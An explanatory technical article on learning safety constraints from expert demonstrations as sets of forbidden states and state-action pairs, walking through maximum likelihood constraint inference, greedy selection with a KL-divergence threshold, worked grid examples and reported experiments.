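# Learning safety constraints as explicit sets of forbidden states and state-action pairs

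## What does it mean to write a learned constraint as a set of forbidden states?

In machine learning and robotics, constraint inference from demonstrations means observing an expert who behaves safely and working out what the expert was avoiding. Another agent can then treat the result as a limit on its own behaviour. Researchers usually assume that they know the expert's goal, and they call the task inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The inferred constraint can be written as a set of states that must never occur, or of actions that the agent must never take in particular states. Researchers call this forbidden set a constraint set, an unsafe set or an avoid set.

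Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, considered it impractical to write the list by hand for a robot with many tasks, because nobody can program in every constraint the robot should obey. Some constraints are also hard to state exactly. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. It is hard to write a function that identifies that terrain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the safe gap between cars merging on a highway changes with speed, traffic and weather. Other constraints are so ordinary that the designer forgets to state them. For example, people who ask a driver to be quick do not add that the driver must avoid killing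 pedestrians. The difficulty of engineering constraints by hand is still the starting point of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026).

### A detour on a small map

In this example, an agent on a map of nine cells starts in A1, has to reach C1, and loses one point for every move. It can move up, down, left or right, but not off the map.

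| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | |
| **2** | → | → | ↓ |
| **1** | start ↑ | | goal |

The short route runs through B1 and takes two moves. The expert, who knows the ground, follows the arrows and takes four. An observer with only the map and the points would have expected the expert to take the short route. If the expert is competent, something not shown on the map must rule that route out.

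*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the inference with two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but the expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower one. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, so an agent that only maximises its reward learns to use the lower bridge, and the lion eats it in the real world. If the agent also takes the expert's detour into account, it can learn to avoid the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

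The detour on the nine cells narrows down what could be forbidden but does not settle it. The expert stood in A1 and in C1, so neither cell is off limits. The expert also moved right twice along row 2, so there is no general ban on moving right. Three candidates remain, any of which would explain the path: the cell B1, the move right out of A1, and the move right out of B1. Other cells, such as B3, could also be off limits without changing the path. Liu and colleagues make this point with a single path that three different forbidden regions explain equally well.

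Each cell is a *state*, each move is an *action*, and a move made in a particular cell is a *state-action pair*. If the only action in C1 is to stop, the map has nine states, five actions and 23 available pairs. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model consisting of the states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the rewards. On this map every move succeeds, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the MDP is *deterministic*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of an expert whom the learner assumes to respect the constraint.

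The map and its points, without the unknown prohibition, form the *nominal model*. Scobee and Sastry (2019) distinguish two kinds in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A generic nominal model is deliberately too broad, such as a model of cars in general, and the inferred constraints narrow it to one car on one road. A baseline nominal model describes a system as it was when people understood it well. Constraints inferred relative to this baseline show what has changed since, such as a new obstacle on the floor.

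The inference depends on knowing the reward. If the expert were rewarded for being in row 2, the same four moves would be no evidence of a prohibition. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, note that it is hard to tell whether a behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both, so they assume the reward is known, as is usual in this literature.

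### The definition and its three elementary forms

Scobee and Sastry define a forbidden set as a subset of all state-action pairs,

$$C \subseteq S \times A,$$

where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. A pair $(s,a)$ belongs to $C$ if taking action $a$ in state $s$ violates some specification of the system. They build such sets from three elementary forms, which they call *minimal constraints*.

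A state constraint $C_{s_i} = \{(s,a) : s = s_i\}$ contains every pair whose state is $s_i$. Forbidding B1 therefore forbids all three moves available there. An action constraint $C_{a_i} = \{(s,a) : a = a_i\}$ contains every pair whose action is $a_i$. A ban on moving right would remove six pairs from the map. A *feature* is a measurable property of a pair, such as speed or terrain. The feature constraint $C_{\phi_i} = \{(s,a) : \phi_i(s,a) > 0\}$ contains every pair for which the feature $\phi_i$ is positive. If B1 and A3 are muddy, a ban on mud removes both cells with one constraint.

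Larger constraints are unions of smaller ones. Scobee and Sastry imagine a generic model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular road has a speed limit of 100 km/h, so the union includes every state with a higher speed. A particular engine cannot deliver more than 4 m/s², so the union also includes every action with a higher acceleration. A state-action pair belongs to the union if it breaks either limit. The first limit is legal and the second is physical, but the set represents both in the same way.

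Scobee and Sastry reduce the three forms to one by adding a yes-or-no feature for each state ("the agent is in B1") and for each action ("the agent moves right"). State and action constraints then become special cases of feature constraints. On the nine cells this gives 14 features, not counting any feature for mud. This makes the search space much smaller. The 23 available pairs allow $2^{23}$ forbidden sets, about 8.4 million, while unions of the 14 state and action constraints produce at most 16,384.

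The drawback is that some subsets of $S \times A$, such as "do not move right out of A1", are not unions of state and action constraints. Forbidding A1 or forbidding the move right would each remove too much, and both would contradict the demonstration. A learner that works only with minimal constraints can find this prohibition only if someone supplies a feature for it, such as "crosses the fence between A1 and B1".

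### When a state is enough, and when it takes a pair

Forbidding a state is enough when the situation itself is unsafe, whatever the agent does next, as when a car has hit a wall. A state-action pair is needed when the same action is harmless in some states and dangerous in others. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that may not accelerate beyond a certain rate if another vehicle is less than a certain distance ahead. The distance is part of the state, the acceleration is the action, and only the combination is forbidden.

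The form a constraint needs also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Suppose 80 km/h is safe on a motorway but unsafe on a village street. If the state is the road and the action is the choice of speed, the constraint forbids the state-action pair (village street, 80 km/h). If the state contains the road and the current speed, a state constraint is enough. If the state contains the speed but not the road, no forbidden set can express the rule, because the safe and unsafe cases are the same entry.

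Rules that depend on time are similarly hard to write as a forbidden set, because a pair is either in the set or not, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), which also defines the true constraint as a set of infeasible pairs, implicitly assumes that constraints do not change with time. A rule such as "never enter B2 after visiting C2" fits only if the modeller adds a record of past visits to the state. The list then grows, because each cell appears once for every history that matters.

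### How the set acts on an agent

A forbidden set does its work by shortening menus. Let $A_s$ be the set of actions available in state $s$. Under the constraint $C$, the agent gets the shorter menu

$$A_s^C = A_s \setminus \{a \in A_s : (s,a) \in C\},$$

that is, the old menu without the forbidden actions. Nothing else in the model changes; the rewards and the transitions stay as they were.

Forbidding state-action pairs may leave some states with no allowed actions. Scobee and Sastry call these *empty states*. Any trajectory that visits one is invalid, because the agent has no valid action to choose there. In a deterministic world, the agent knows in advance where each action leads, so it can avoid empty states. The forbidden set therefore also includes every state-action pair that leads to one. Forbidding these pairs may create more empty states, so the process is repeated until it adds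 no new pairs.

A five-cell example shows how this happens. Cells 1 to 4 lie in a row, and cell 5 is the goal. From cell 1, the agent can walk right to cell 2 or take a ring road to cell 5. From cell 2, it can return to cell 1 or continue to cell 3. Cell 3 is ice, so the agent can only slide right into cell 4, which leads to the goal. Each move along the row carries a penalty of one point and the ring road carries a penalty of six, so the nominal agent takes the row, for a total penalty of four. Now suppose a constraint forbids cell 4.

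| Cell | Nominal menu | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, ring road | right, ring road | right, ring road | right, ring road |
| 2 | left, right | left, right | left, right | left |
| 3 | right | right | *empty* | *empty* |
| 4 | right | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* |
| 5 | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The first pass removes the only action in cell 4. The second removes the slide from cell 3 into cell 4, which leaves cell 3 with no actions, although the original constraint did not forbid it. The third removes the step from cell 2 onto the ice. The agent can still go back from cell 2, so moving there from cell 1 remains legal, though it achieves nothing, and a fourth pass removes nothing more. There are now three forbidden pairs instead of one, and the agent takes the ring road.

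Researchers who study *shields*, filters that remove unsafe actions from an agent's choices, use game theory to reach the same division. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls a state winning if some strategy keeps every later state safe, and computes the losing states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. Cells 1, 2 and 5 are winning. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), which calls winning states "controllable", states the resulting guarantee that every winning state has at least one allowed action and that every allowed action leads to another winning state. An agent that starts in a winning state can therefore choose freely among the allowed actions without ever running out of them.

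The same filter works on an agent with a random policy. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) writes the shield as a function with the value 1 for safe pairs and 0 for unsafe ones, multiplies the probability of each action by that value, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, an agent in B2 of the first map might move down with probability 0.5, right with 0.3, and up and left with 0.1 each. If B1 is forbidden, the probability of moving down becomes 0, right rises to 0.6, and up and left rise to 0.2 each.

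Control engineers call the states in which failure has already happened the *failure set*. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and all others from which failure can no longer be avoided. In the example, the failure set is cell 4 and the tube is cells 3 and 4. In the continuous version that Qadri and colleagues use, an expert drives through a forest. The failure set is where the trees stand, and the tube also includes every position and speed from which the driver can no longer miss a tree. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who avoids the failure set and one who avoids the tube have the same optimal policies, so safe demonstrations cannot separate the two. Nobody who watches the expert on the ring road can tell whether cell 3 is forbidden in itself or only because the ice makes cell 4 unavoidable from there. The distinction would begin to matter if someone gritted the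 ice, because the expert could then leave cell 3 without entering cell 4.

The recursive rule removes a pair only when the pair is certain to lead to an empty state. If the agent slid into cell 4 only one time in ten, the rule would keep the pair. Scobee and Sastry admit that the meaning of an empty state is less obvious in such cases and depends on the system.

### Hard and soft constraints

Everything so far has concerned *hard* constraints, which the agent may never break. A *soft* constraint may be broken at a price or within a budget. The usual framework for the budget is the constrained MDP, which adds to the ordinary model a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ for each pair and a budget $\alpha$, and requires that

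$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \alpha .$$

The left side is the expected total cost of a run, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later costs less weight. Anwar and colleagues explain that a budget of zero makes this a hard constraint, since a policy can then never visit a pair with a non-zero cost. Those pairs make up the forbidden set. With a larger budget, the set no longer describes what the agent may do. If entering B1 costs 1, the budget is 0.1 and there is no discount, the agent may take the short way in one run out of ten.

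Gaurav and colleagues explain the difference between hard and soft constraints with a limit of three units of energy. Under a hard constraint, every run must stay within the limit. Their soft constraint applies to the average across runs, so one run may use five units if others use less. Even the hard constraint could not be written directly as a forbidden set on the nine cells, because no single move breaks it. The modeller would first have to add the energy used so far to the state.

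They also argue that hard constraints suit deterministic worlds but are inadequate in random ones, where an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. On a road with occasional black ice, the only policy that never skids may be to stay at home. Soft constraints also allow for noisy sensors and for experts who sometimes make mistakes. That is a serious advantage, but the learner then recovers a limit on an average over many runs, which gives no assurance about the next run.

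### A penalty or a network instead of a list

The most common alternative to a list is to leave every action available and penalize the bad ones. In the grid worlds of *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), an agent loses 4 points for a straight step and 50 for violating a constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. Leaving aside the random failures that the experiments also include, the agent will take twelve extra straight steps to avoid a single violation, because it loses only 48 points, but it will accept the violation if the detour takes thirteen, which would lose it 52. Penalties do hold more information than a list. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) defines the constraints as a function that assigns a real number to each combination of state, action and next state, whereas a forbidden set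 records only a yes or a no for each state-action pair.

Chou and colleagues object that a car absolutely must avoid a collision, whereas a penalty only discourages one. They also object that once the constraint is part of the reward, an observer can no longer tell whether the expert made a movement to avoid the penalty or because it suited the task anyway. This makes it difficult to learn a constraint that holds for tasks with other cost functions. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a penalty and a constraint fit the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour once the reward changes. A penalty is still the better description of an expert who does make trade-offs, such as a cyclist who will ride through a puddle to save ten minutes but not to save one.

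The other alternative replaces the list with a neural network. Anwar and colleagues train a network to score each state-action pair from 0 to 1, where 1 means allowed. A trajectory's score is the product of its pairs' scores, so one score near zero is enough to mark the whole trajectory as forbidden. A cut-off converts the scores back into a set of forbidden pairs; *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning* uses 0.5. The network can score pairs too numerous to list, such as every combination of joint angles and motor forces in a robot. Most current work uses this approach. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, learn a neural function $c$ over pairs and require $c \le 0$ at every step.

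The conversion is not exact, because scores from such a network never quite reach 0 or 1. Anwar and colleagues note that no policy would satisfy a budget of exactly zero, so they train with a very small positive budget, which makes the hard constraint soft during training. A network is also harder to check and correct than a list of forbidden cells. A person can find B3 on the list, ask why it is there and cross it out, but has to query a network to learn B3's score and has no entry to delete. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) explores another option, which is to write the constraint as a logic formula.

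### Two ways for a learned set to be wrong

A *false positive* is an allowed state or state-action pair that the learned set includes. A *false negative* is a forbidden one that the learned set leaves out. Suppose B1 is the only forbidden cell on the nine-cell map. A learned list of B1 and B3 has one false positive, B3, and an empty list has one false negative, B1.

False positives and false negatives have unequal consequences. A false positive takes options away, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* warns that a shield with such errors can discard safe actions that were also the best ones. A false negative lets the agent enter states the expert was avoiding. Neither error necessarily shows up on the task that produced the demonstrations. An agent going from A1 to C1 has no reason to visit B3, so wrongly forbidding B3 does no harm until a later agent has to go there. Similarly,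 if there is a pit at A3, the four recorded moves don't reveal it.

For this reason, published error rates need careful reading. In Scobee and Sastry, the "false positive rate" is the share of selected constraints that are not true constraints. For the list of B1 and B3, that rate is one half, while the share of allowed cells that the list wrongly forbids is one in eight.

Errors can also spread through the recursive rule. If cell 4 on the icy road is harmless but the learner lists it as forbidden, the rule also forbids cell 3, and the agent loses six points on the ring road instead of four on the straight one. If cell 4 is deadly but missing from the list, the agent is still allowed onto the ice, and it cannot turn back after cell 2.

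## How is the most likely forbidden set found from demonstrations?

The expert's detour on the nine-cell map has several possible explanations, and a learner needs a way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry proposed one at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The learner first works out what people with the expert's goal would do if nothing were forbidden. If no demonstrator enters a cell that many of these people would pass through, a ban on that cell is a good explanation, and it is a better one the more of them would pass through. Chou and colleagues had already inferred constraints from routes that would have beaten the demonstrated ones, but Scobee and Sastry object that this method offers no principle for ranking the constraints those routes suggest.

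### The maximum entropy model of a demonstrator

The comparison requires a probability for every trajectory. Scobee and Sastry take it from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict which way drivers go. The model assumes that demonstrators prefer routes with higher rewards but do not always take the best one. Many probability distributions fit that description. Ziebart and colleagues consider those that reproduce the demonstrators' average features, such as miles on motorways and number of left turns. Among these they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no route more than the averages require. In a deterministic MDP the result is

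$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory and $R(\xi)$ its total reward. The sum $Z$ runs over every trajectory that the model allows within a fixed number of steps, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with the same reward are equally probable, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by $e^\beta$. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrators stick to the task: at 0 they move at random, and as it grows they approach perfection. Scobee and Sastry treat $\beta$ as part of the reward and drop it from the notation, which amounts to setting it to 1.

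Suppose a walker can reach the station through an alley, along a road or over a hill, with rewards of −2, −3 and −4. Each route has one cell that the other two do not use.

| Route | Reward $R$ | $e^R$ | Nominal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alley | −2 | 0.135 | 0.665 |
| Road | −3 | 0.050 | 0.245 |
| Hill | −4 | 0.018 | 0.090 |

The model assigns probabilities to whole routes, whereas a common alternative assigns them at each junction, according to the best reward still obtainable after each turn. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. Their own model gives each path a probability of one third, while the junction model gives half to the path that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the others. A learner that used the junction model to estimate how much traffic a cell should have had would therefore get an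 answer that depended on how the junctions were drawn.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time. On just under half of the trips, less than 90% of the distance matched. People often leave the predicted route when nothing forbids it, so a learner should not infer a prohibition from every departure.

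### The best constraint removes the most expected traffic

Ziebart and colleagues use this model to learn an unknown reward, while Scobee and Sastry keep the reward fixed and look for the forbidden set that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume that all candidate constraints are equally probable before seeing any demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the most probable constraint given the demonstrations is then the one under which the demonstrations are most likely, so they call the method maximum likelihood constraint inference. Under this assumption, even an odd constraint, such as a ban on a cell in the middle of an empty room, is initially as probable as a ban on a cell at the edge of a cliff.

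Under a forbidden set $C$, every trajectory that breaks it has probability zero. The remaining trajectories keep their rewards, but the sum over them shrinks from $Z$ to some smaller $Z(C)$. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent demonstrations, none of which breaks $C$, the likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}.$$

If any demonstration violates $C$, the likelihood is zero, which rules out that candidate. The product is the same for all the other candidates, because the rewards of the demonstrations do not depend on $C$. Only $Z(C)$ differs between them, so the most likely candidate is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$.

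Let $p(C)$ be the probability, on the nominal model, of all the trajectories that $C$ removes. Removing them takes the same share out of the sum, so $Z(C) = Z\,(1 - p(C))$, a step that Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, write out in full. The probability of each demonstration therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-p(C))$. The search for the most likely constraint becomes

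$$C^* = \arg\max_{C} \; p(C) \quad \text{such that } C \text{ removes no demonstration.}$$

Suppose three people demonstrate the walk to the station, and all take the road. Forbidding the alley's cell removes 0.665 of the expected traffic and raises the probability of each demonstration from 0.245 to 0.731. Forbidding the hill's cell removes 0.090 and raises it only to 0.269. Both bans are consistent with the demonstrations, but the ban on the alley explains them much better because most people would otherwise have taken the alley.

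The same calculation applies to the detour on the nine-cell map. Seven routes lead from A1 to C1 in at most four moves. The two-move route has a probability of 0.552, and each of the six four-move routes, including the expert's, has a probability of 0.075.

| Candidate | Routes removed | Probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cell B1 | 6 | 0.925 |
| Moving right out of A1 | 5 | 0.851 |
| Moving right out of B1 | 5 | 0.851 |
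| Moving left, anywhere | 1 | 0.075 |
| Cell B3 | 0 | 0 |

A ban on B1 scores highest because it leaves only the expert's own route. Its advantage over the ban on moving right out of B1 has little to do with evidence. Forbidding the cell forbids every move out of it, including that one, so it always removes at least as much. Whenever one candidate contains another and both fit the demonstrations, the larger one scores at least as well. Stocking and colleagues warn of this effect when they divide a continuous range of states into regions. A larger region can "explain away" more of what looks odd in a demonstration, so they recommend candidate regions of equal size.

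B3 scores zero because no route of four moves or fewer goes there, and more walks between A1 and C1 would not change that.

### Why the unrestricted optimum is useless

The preference for larger sets makes the learner forbid too much if it may choose any subset of $S \times A$. Scobee and Sastry note that the most likely set then always forbids every state-action pair that does not occur in the demonstrations. No other set can exclude more trajectory probability without excluding a demonstration.

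On the nine-cell map, the expert used five pairs: four moves and the stop in C1. The optimum forbids the other 18. Under this constraint, an agent can only retrace the expert's path, and an agent that starts in B3 has no allowed action. The likelihood does not penalize such a set. The demonstration has probability 1 under it, the same as under the ban on B1 alone. If the learner allows for longer routes, the demonstration's probability under the ban on B1 falls below 1, because people could also wander along row 3, and the set of 18 pairs scores strictly better.

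Scobee and Sastry consider several remedies. The designer can write a library of plausible constraints and let the learner choose only from those, but this requires someone who knows the system well. The learner can also subtract a penalty for the number of minimal constraints in the set. This discourages the useless optimum, but the learner then has to compare all combinations of minimal constraints, and the number of combinations doubles with each added state, action or feature. A 9-by-9 grid with eight actions and three features has $2^{92}$ combinations, about $5 \times 10^{27}$.

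A *greedy* algorithm, which always takes the best next step without looking further ahead, takes less computation. Its candidates are the minimal constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. The algorithm adds the candidate that most improves the explanation of the demonstrations, then the next best, and stops when another would improve it too little. Without this stopping rule, it would eventually reach the useless optimum, which forbids every state, action and feature that never appears in the demonstrations but has a nonzero probability under the model.

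### Scoring every candidate in one sweep

Picking the best minimal constraint requires the share of nominal trajectories that would pass through each state, use each action or show each feature. Scobee and Sastry turn all three into yes-or-no features and compute all the shares at once with their first algorithm.

The algorithm needs a policy that describes how demonstrators would behave on the nominal model, which it computes with the backward pass of a procedure by Ziebart and colleagues. Working back from the end of the run, this pass sums the exponentiated rewards of all possible continuations of each action. An action's probability in a state is its sum divided by the total for all actions in that state, so actions with many high-reward continuations are more probable. The procedure does this without listing every trajectory, which would be infeasible because the number of trajectories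 grows exponentially with the length of the run.

The forward half of the procedure then steps through time from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Constraint inference instead needs the share of trajectories that a ban on the state would remove. If half of all trajectories cross a cell twice and the other half never do, the expected number of visits is 1, but banning the cell would remove only half of the trajectories. Scobee and Sastry therefore change the forward half so that each trajectory counts at most once for each feature.

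For every state $s$ and time $t$, the algorithm keeps the probability $D_{s,t}$ that the demonstrator is in $s$. For each feature, it also keeps the probability $\Phi_{s,t}$ that the demonstrator is in $s$ and has already shown the feature. When an action in $s$ shows the feature, the algorithm adds only the difference $D_{s,t} - \Phi_{s,t}$, which is the probability that the demonstrator is in $s$ and has not shown the feature before. It then moves both quantities on to the next states according to the policy and the transition probabilities, and repeats until the last time step.

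A world with two cells, X and Y, is small enough to work through by hand. The demonstrator starts in X and has three turns. On each turn, it stays in its current cell or switches to the other with equal probability. The feature is "acts from Y".

- On the first turn the demonstrator is in X, so nobody has shown the feature.
- On the second turn half of the demonstrators are in Y. All of them are new, which brings the total to 0.5.
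- On the third turn half are in Y again, but half of those were there before. Only 0.25 is new, and the total is 0.75.

The correct share is 0.75, because a quarter of the demonstrators stay in X throughout, whereas the ordinary count would give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. At the end of the sweep, each feature's total equals the $p(C)$ of the minimal constraint that forbids it, so the learner can read every candidate's score from one table.

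### Picking constraints one at a time

The second algorithm builds the list. It starts with an empty forbidden set and repeats four steps:

1. Run the sweep on the model with all the constraints found so far.
2. Discard every candidate that some demonstration breaks, and take the one with the highest score among the rest.
3. Work out how much closer this candidate would bring the model's predictions to the demonstrations.
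4. If the improvement is no larger than a threshold, stop and return the list. Otherwise add the candidate to the list and begin again.

The second step rules out a candidate constraint if even one demonstration violates it. If one walker cuts through the alley while a thousand others take the road, the learner can no longer infer that the alley is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the learner may then end up with a less restrictive set. Later methods tolerate some violations in the demonstrations.

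In the third step, Scobee and Sastry measure closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $P_\mathcal{D}(\xi)$ be the share of the demonstrations that follow trajectory $\xi$, and $P_C(\xi)$ the probability of $\xi$ under the constraints found so far. The divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\mathcal{D} \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_{\xi} P_\mathcal{D}(\xi) \ln \frac{P_\mathcal{D}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)}.$$

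It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the predictions get worse.

All three people on the way to the station took the road, so $P_\mathcal{D}$ is 1 for the road and 0 for the other routes. The divergence is therefore $-\ln P_C(\text{road})$.

| Forbidden cells | Probability of the road | Divergence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 1.41 | |
| Alley | 0.731 | 0.31 | 1.09 |
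| Alley and hill | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry use in their experiments, the learner adds the alley and then the hill.

The evidence for banning the hill is weak. If only the alley were closed, each walker would still choose the road with probability 0.731, so all three would avoid the hill with probability $0.731^3$, or 39%. The learner adds the hill to the list anyway. If the hill is in fact open, this is a false positive. The evidence for banning the alley is much stronger, because under the nominal model three walkers would all avoid an open alley less than 4% of the time.

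### What the stopping threshold measures

Scobee and Sastry chose the divergence over the likelihood because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. Forbidding the alley makes the data about 27 times as likely for three walkers and about 710 times as likely for six walkers who all take the road. It reduces the divergence by 1.09 in both cases, so the same threshold can work for data sets of different sizes.

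The reduction has a simple form. Adding a constraint that removes a share $p$ of the traffic predicted so far multiplies the probability of every demonstration by $1/(1-p)$. The divergence therefore falls by

$$\Delta = -\ln(1-p),$$

whichever trajectories the demonstrations follow. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to $p = 0.095$. The rule thus comes down to this: keep adding constraints as long as some unused state, action or feature should have turned up in more than about one trajectory in ten.

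The share $p$ is measured on the current model, so the order of the picks matters. On the original model, the hill carries 0.090 of the traffic, and forbidding it would reduce the divergence by 0.094, just below the threshold. Once the alley is forbidden, its traffic moves to other routes, the hill's share rises to 0.269, and forbidding the hill passes the threshold easily. A mistaken early pick can therefore make later mistakes look well supported.

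The threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so it does not account for how much evidence there is. If $N$ independent demonstrators behave as the model predicts, the chance that all of them miss a legal cell is $(1-p)^N$, which equals $e^{-N\Delta}$. For a cell that only just passes a threshold of 0.1, that chance is 74% with three demonstrations, 37% with ten, and about one in 22,000 with a hundred. Keeping the chance at 5% with only three demonstrations would require a threshold of about 1.0. The learner would then still forbid the alley but not the hill.

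The effect of the threshold also depends on how the designer scales the reward. If the walkers care three times as much about the length of the route, so that the rewards become −6, −9 and −12, the hill carries less than 5% of the traffic once the alley is closed. Forbidding the hill would then reduce the divergence by 0.05, so the learner stops before forbidding it. The designer therefore has to know both what the demonstrators want and how strictly they pursue it, which $\beta$ represents.

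### How far the greedy search can fall short

Picking one constraint at a time does not always produce the best combination. Suppose the demonstrators take a towpath and leave four other routes unused. Forbidden cells could explain this, with three candidates, and some routes pass through two of them.

| Route | Nominal probability | Cells on the route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | ford |
| 2 | 0.22 | ford, gate |
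| 3 | 0.22 | gate, quarry |
| 4 | 0.20 | quarry |
| Towpath | 0.16 | none of these |

The greedy learner starts with the gate because it removes 0.44, while the ford and the quarry remove 0.42 each. Its next pick, say the ford, adds only the 0.20 of route 1, for a total of 0.64. The ford and the quarry together would have removed all four routes, for a total of 0.84. With a low threshold, the learner goes on to add the quarry and ends up with three entries instead of two. The algorithm never drops an entry, so the gate stays on the list even though the other two cells cover every route it removes.

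Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on this loss. They observe that their task is an instance of the *maximum coverage problem*, which asks for a fixed number of overlapping sets that together cover as much as possible. Here the things to cover are the trajectories that a constraint may remove without removing a demonstration, and each one counts in proportion to its probability. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. For the greedy method, however, there is a known guarantee, and Scobee and Sastry carry it over to constraints. After $i$ picks, the list removes at least

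$$1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$$

of the probability that the best possible union of $i$ candidates would remove.

The formula comes from tracking the gap between the coverage of the greedy list and that of the best $i$ sets. At any point, the best $i$ sets together cover at least this much that the list does not, so at least one of them would add at least $1/i$ of the gap. The greedy pick adds at least as much. Each pick therefore leaves at most $(i-1)/i$ of the gap, and $i$ picks leave at most $((i-1)/i)^i$ of the initial gap.

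| Picks $i$ | Guaranteed share of the best removal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.704 |
| 6 | 0.665 |
| No limit | 0.632 |

The limiting value is $1 - 1/e$. In the example with the ford and the gate, the greedy pair removes 0.64 of a possible 0.84, or 76%, which is close to the worst case for two picks.

The guarantee applies to the probability removed, but the aim was to make the demonstrations likely. A set can meet the guarantee and still make them much less likely than the best set would. The greedy pair leaves the towpath with a probability of 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, while the best pair gives it a probability of 1. Over ten demonstrations, that makes the data more than 3,000 times as likely under the best pair. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the listed cells are actually forbidden. As the hill example shows, a list can remove as much traffic as any list could and still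 include cells that were never forbidden.

### A grid with known constraints

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid whose true constraints they knew. Agents travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner and can move in eight directions. The reward is the negative of the distance travelled. Some cells produce a "green" or a "blue" feature. The true model contains all three kinds of constraint: on a feature, on an action and on states. The learner gets the grid without these constraints, plus 100 demonstrations drawn from the true model's maximum entropy distribution.

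The constraints the learner selected matched true ones. Scobee's doctoral thesis, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that the learner selected six in total, starting with the feature constraint, then the action constraint, then the state constraints. This order is expected because a feature or an action can occur on many routes, so banning it usually removes more traffic than banning one cell.

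The method missed one true constraint, which forbids moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway, so forbidding it explains almost nothing about the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same journey would not help much, because the threshold requires about a tenth of the expected traffic and this move will never have that much. The omission is harmless for this journey, but an agent with a goal in the upper left could break the constraint on every step.

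Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten independent draws for each setting. Lower thresholds let the algorithm run longer and raised the share of selected constraints that were false. More demonstrations lowered that share. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned model overfitted, matching the data closely but often being wrong. As in the useless optimum, though on a smaller scale, the learner forbade places that a few people happened not to visit. A threshold of 0.1 gave few false positives when there were enough demonstrations, and the model still fitted the data fairly well.

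In this test, the simulated agents follow exactly the probability model that the learner assumes, the learner has the correct reward, and every true constraint is on the list of candidates. The experiment therefore confirms that the search works when its assumptions hold. Scobee and Sastry also used it to set the threshold for their second experiment, where none of these conditions was certain to hold.

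### Sixteen people and an obstacle

In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and converted each walk into a trajectory on that grid. The walkers' reward was unknown, so they used the method of Ziebart and colleagues to estimate it from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The empty floor serves as a baseline nominal model. They considered only constraints on states.

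The learner detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor but did not list every cell that the obstacle covered. The listed cells already made the others unlikely to be visited, so banning the others would have explained too little to pass the threshold. An agent that started from a different side of the room might therefore walk into an unlisted cell of the obstacle.
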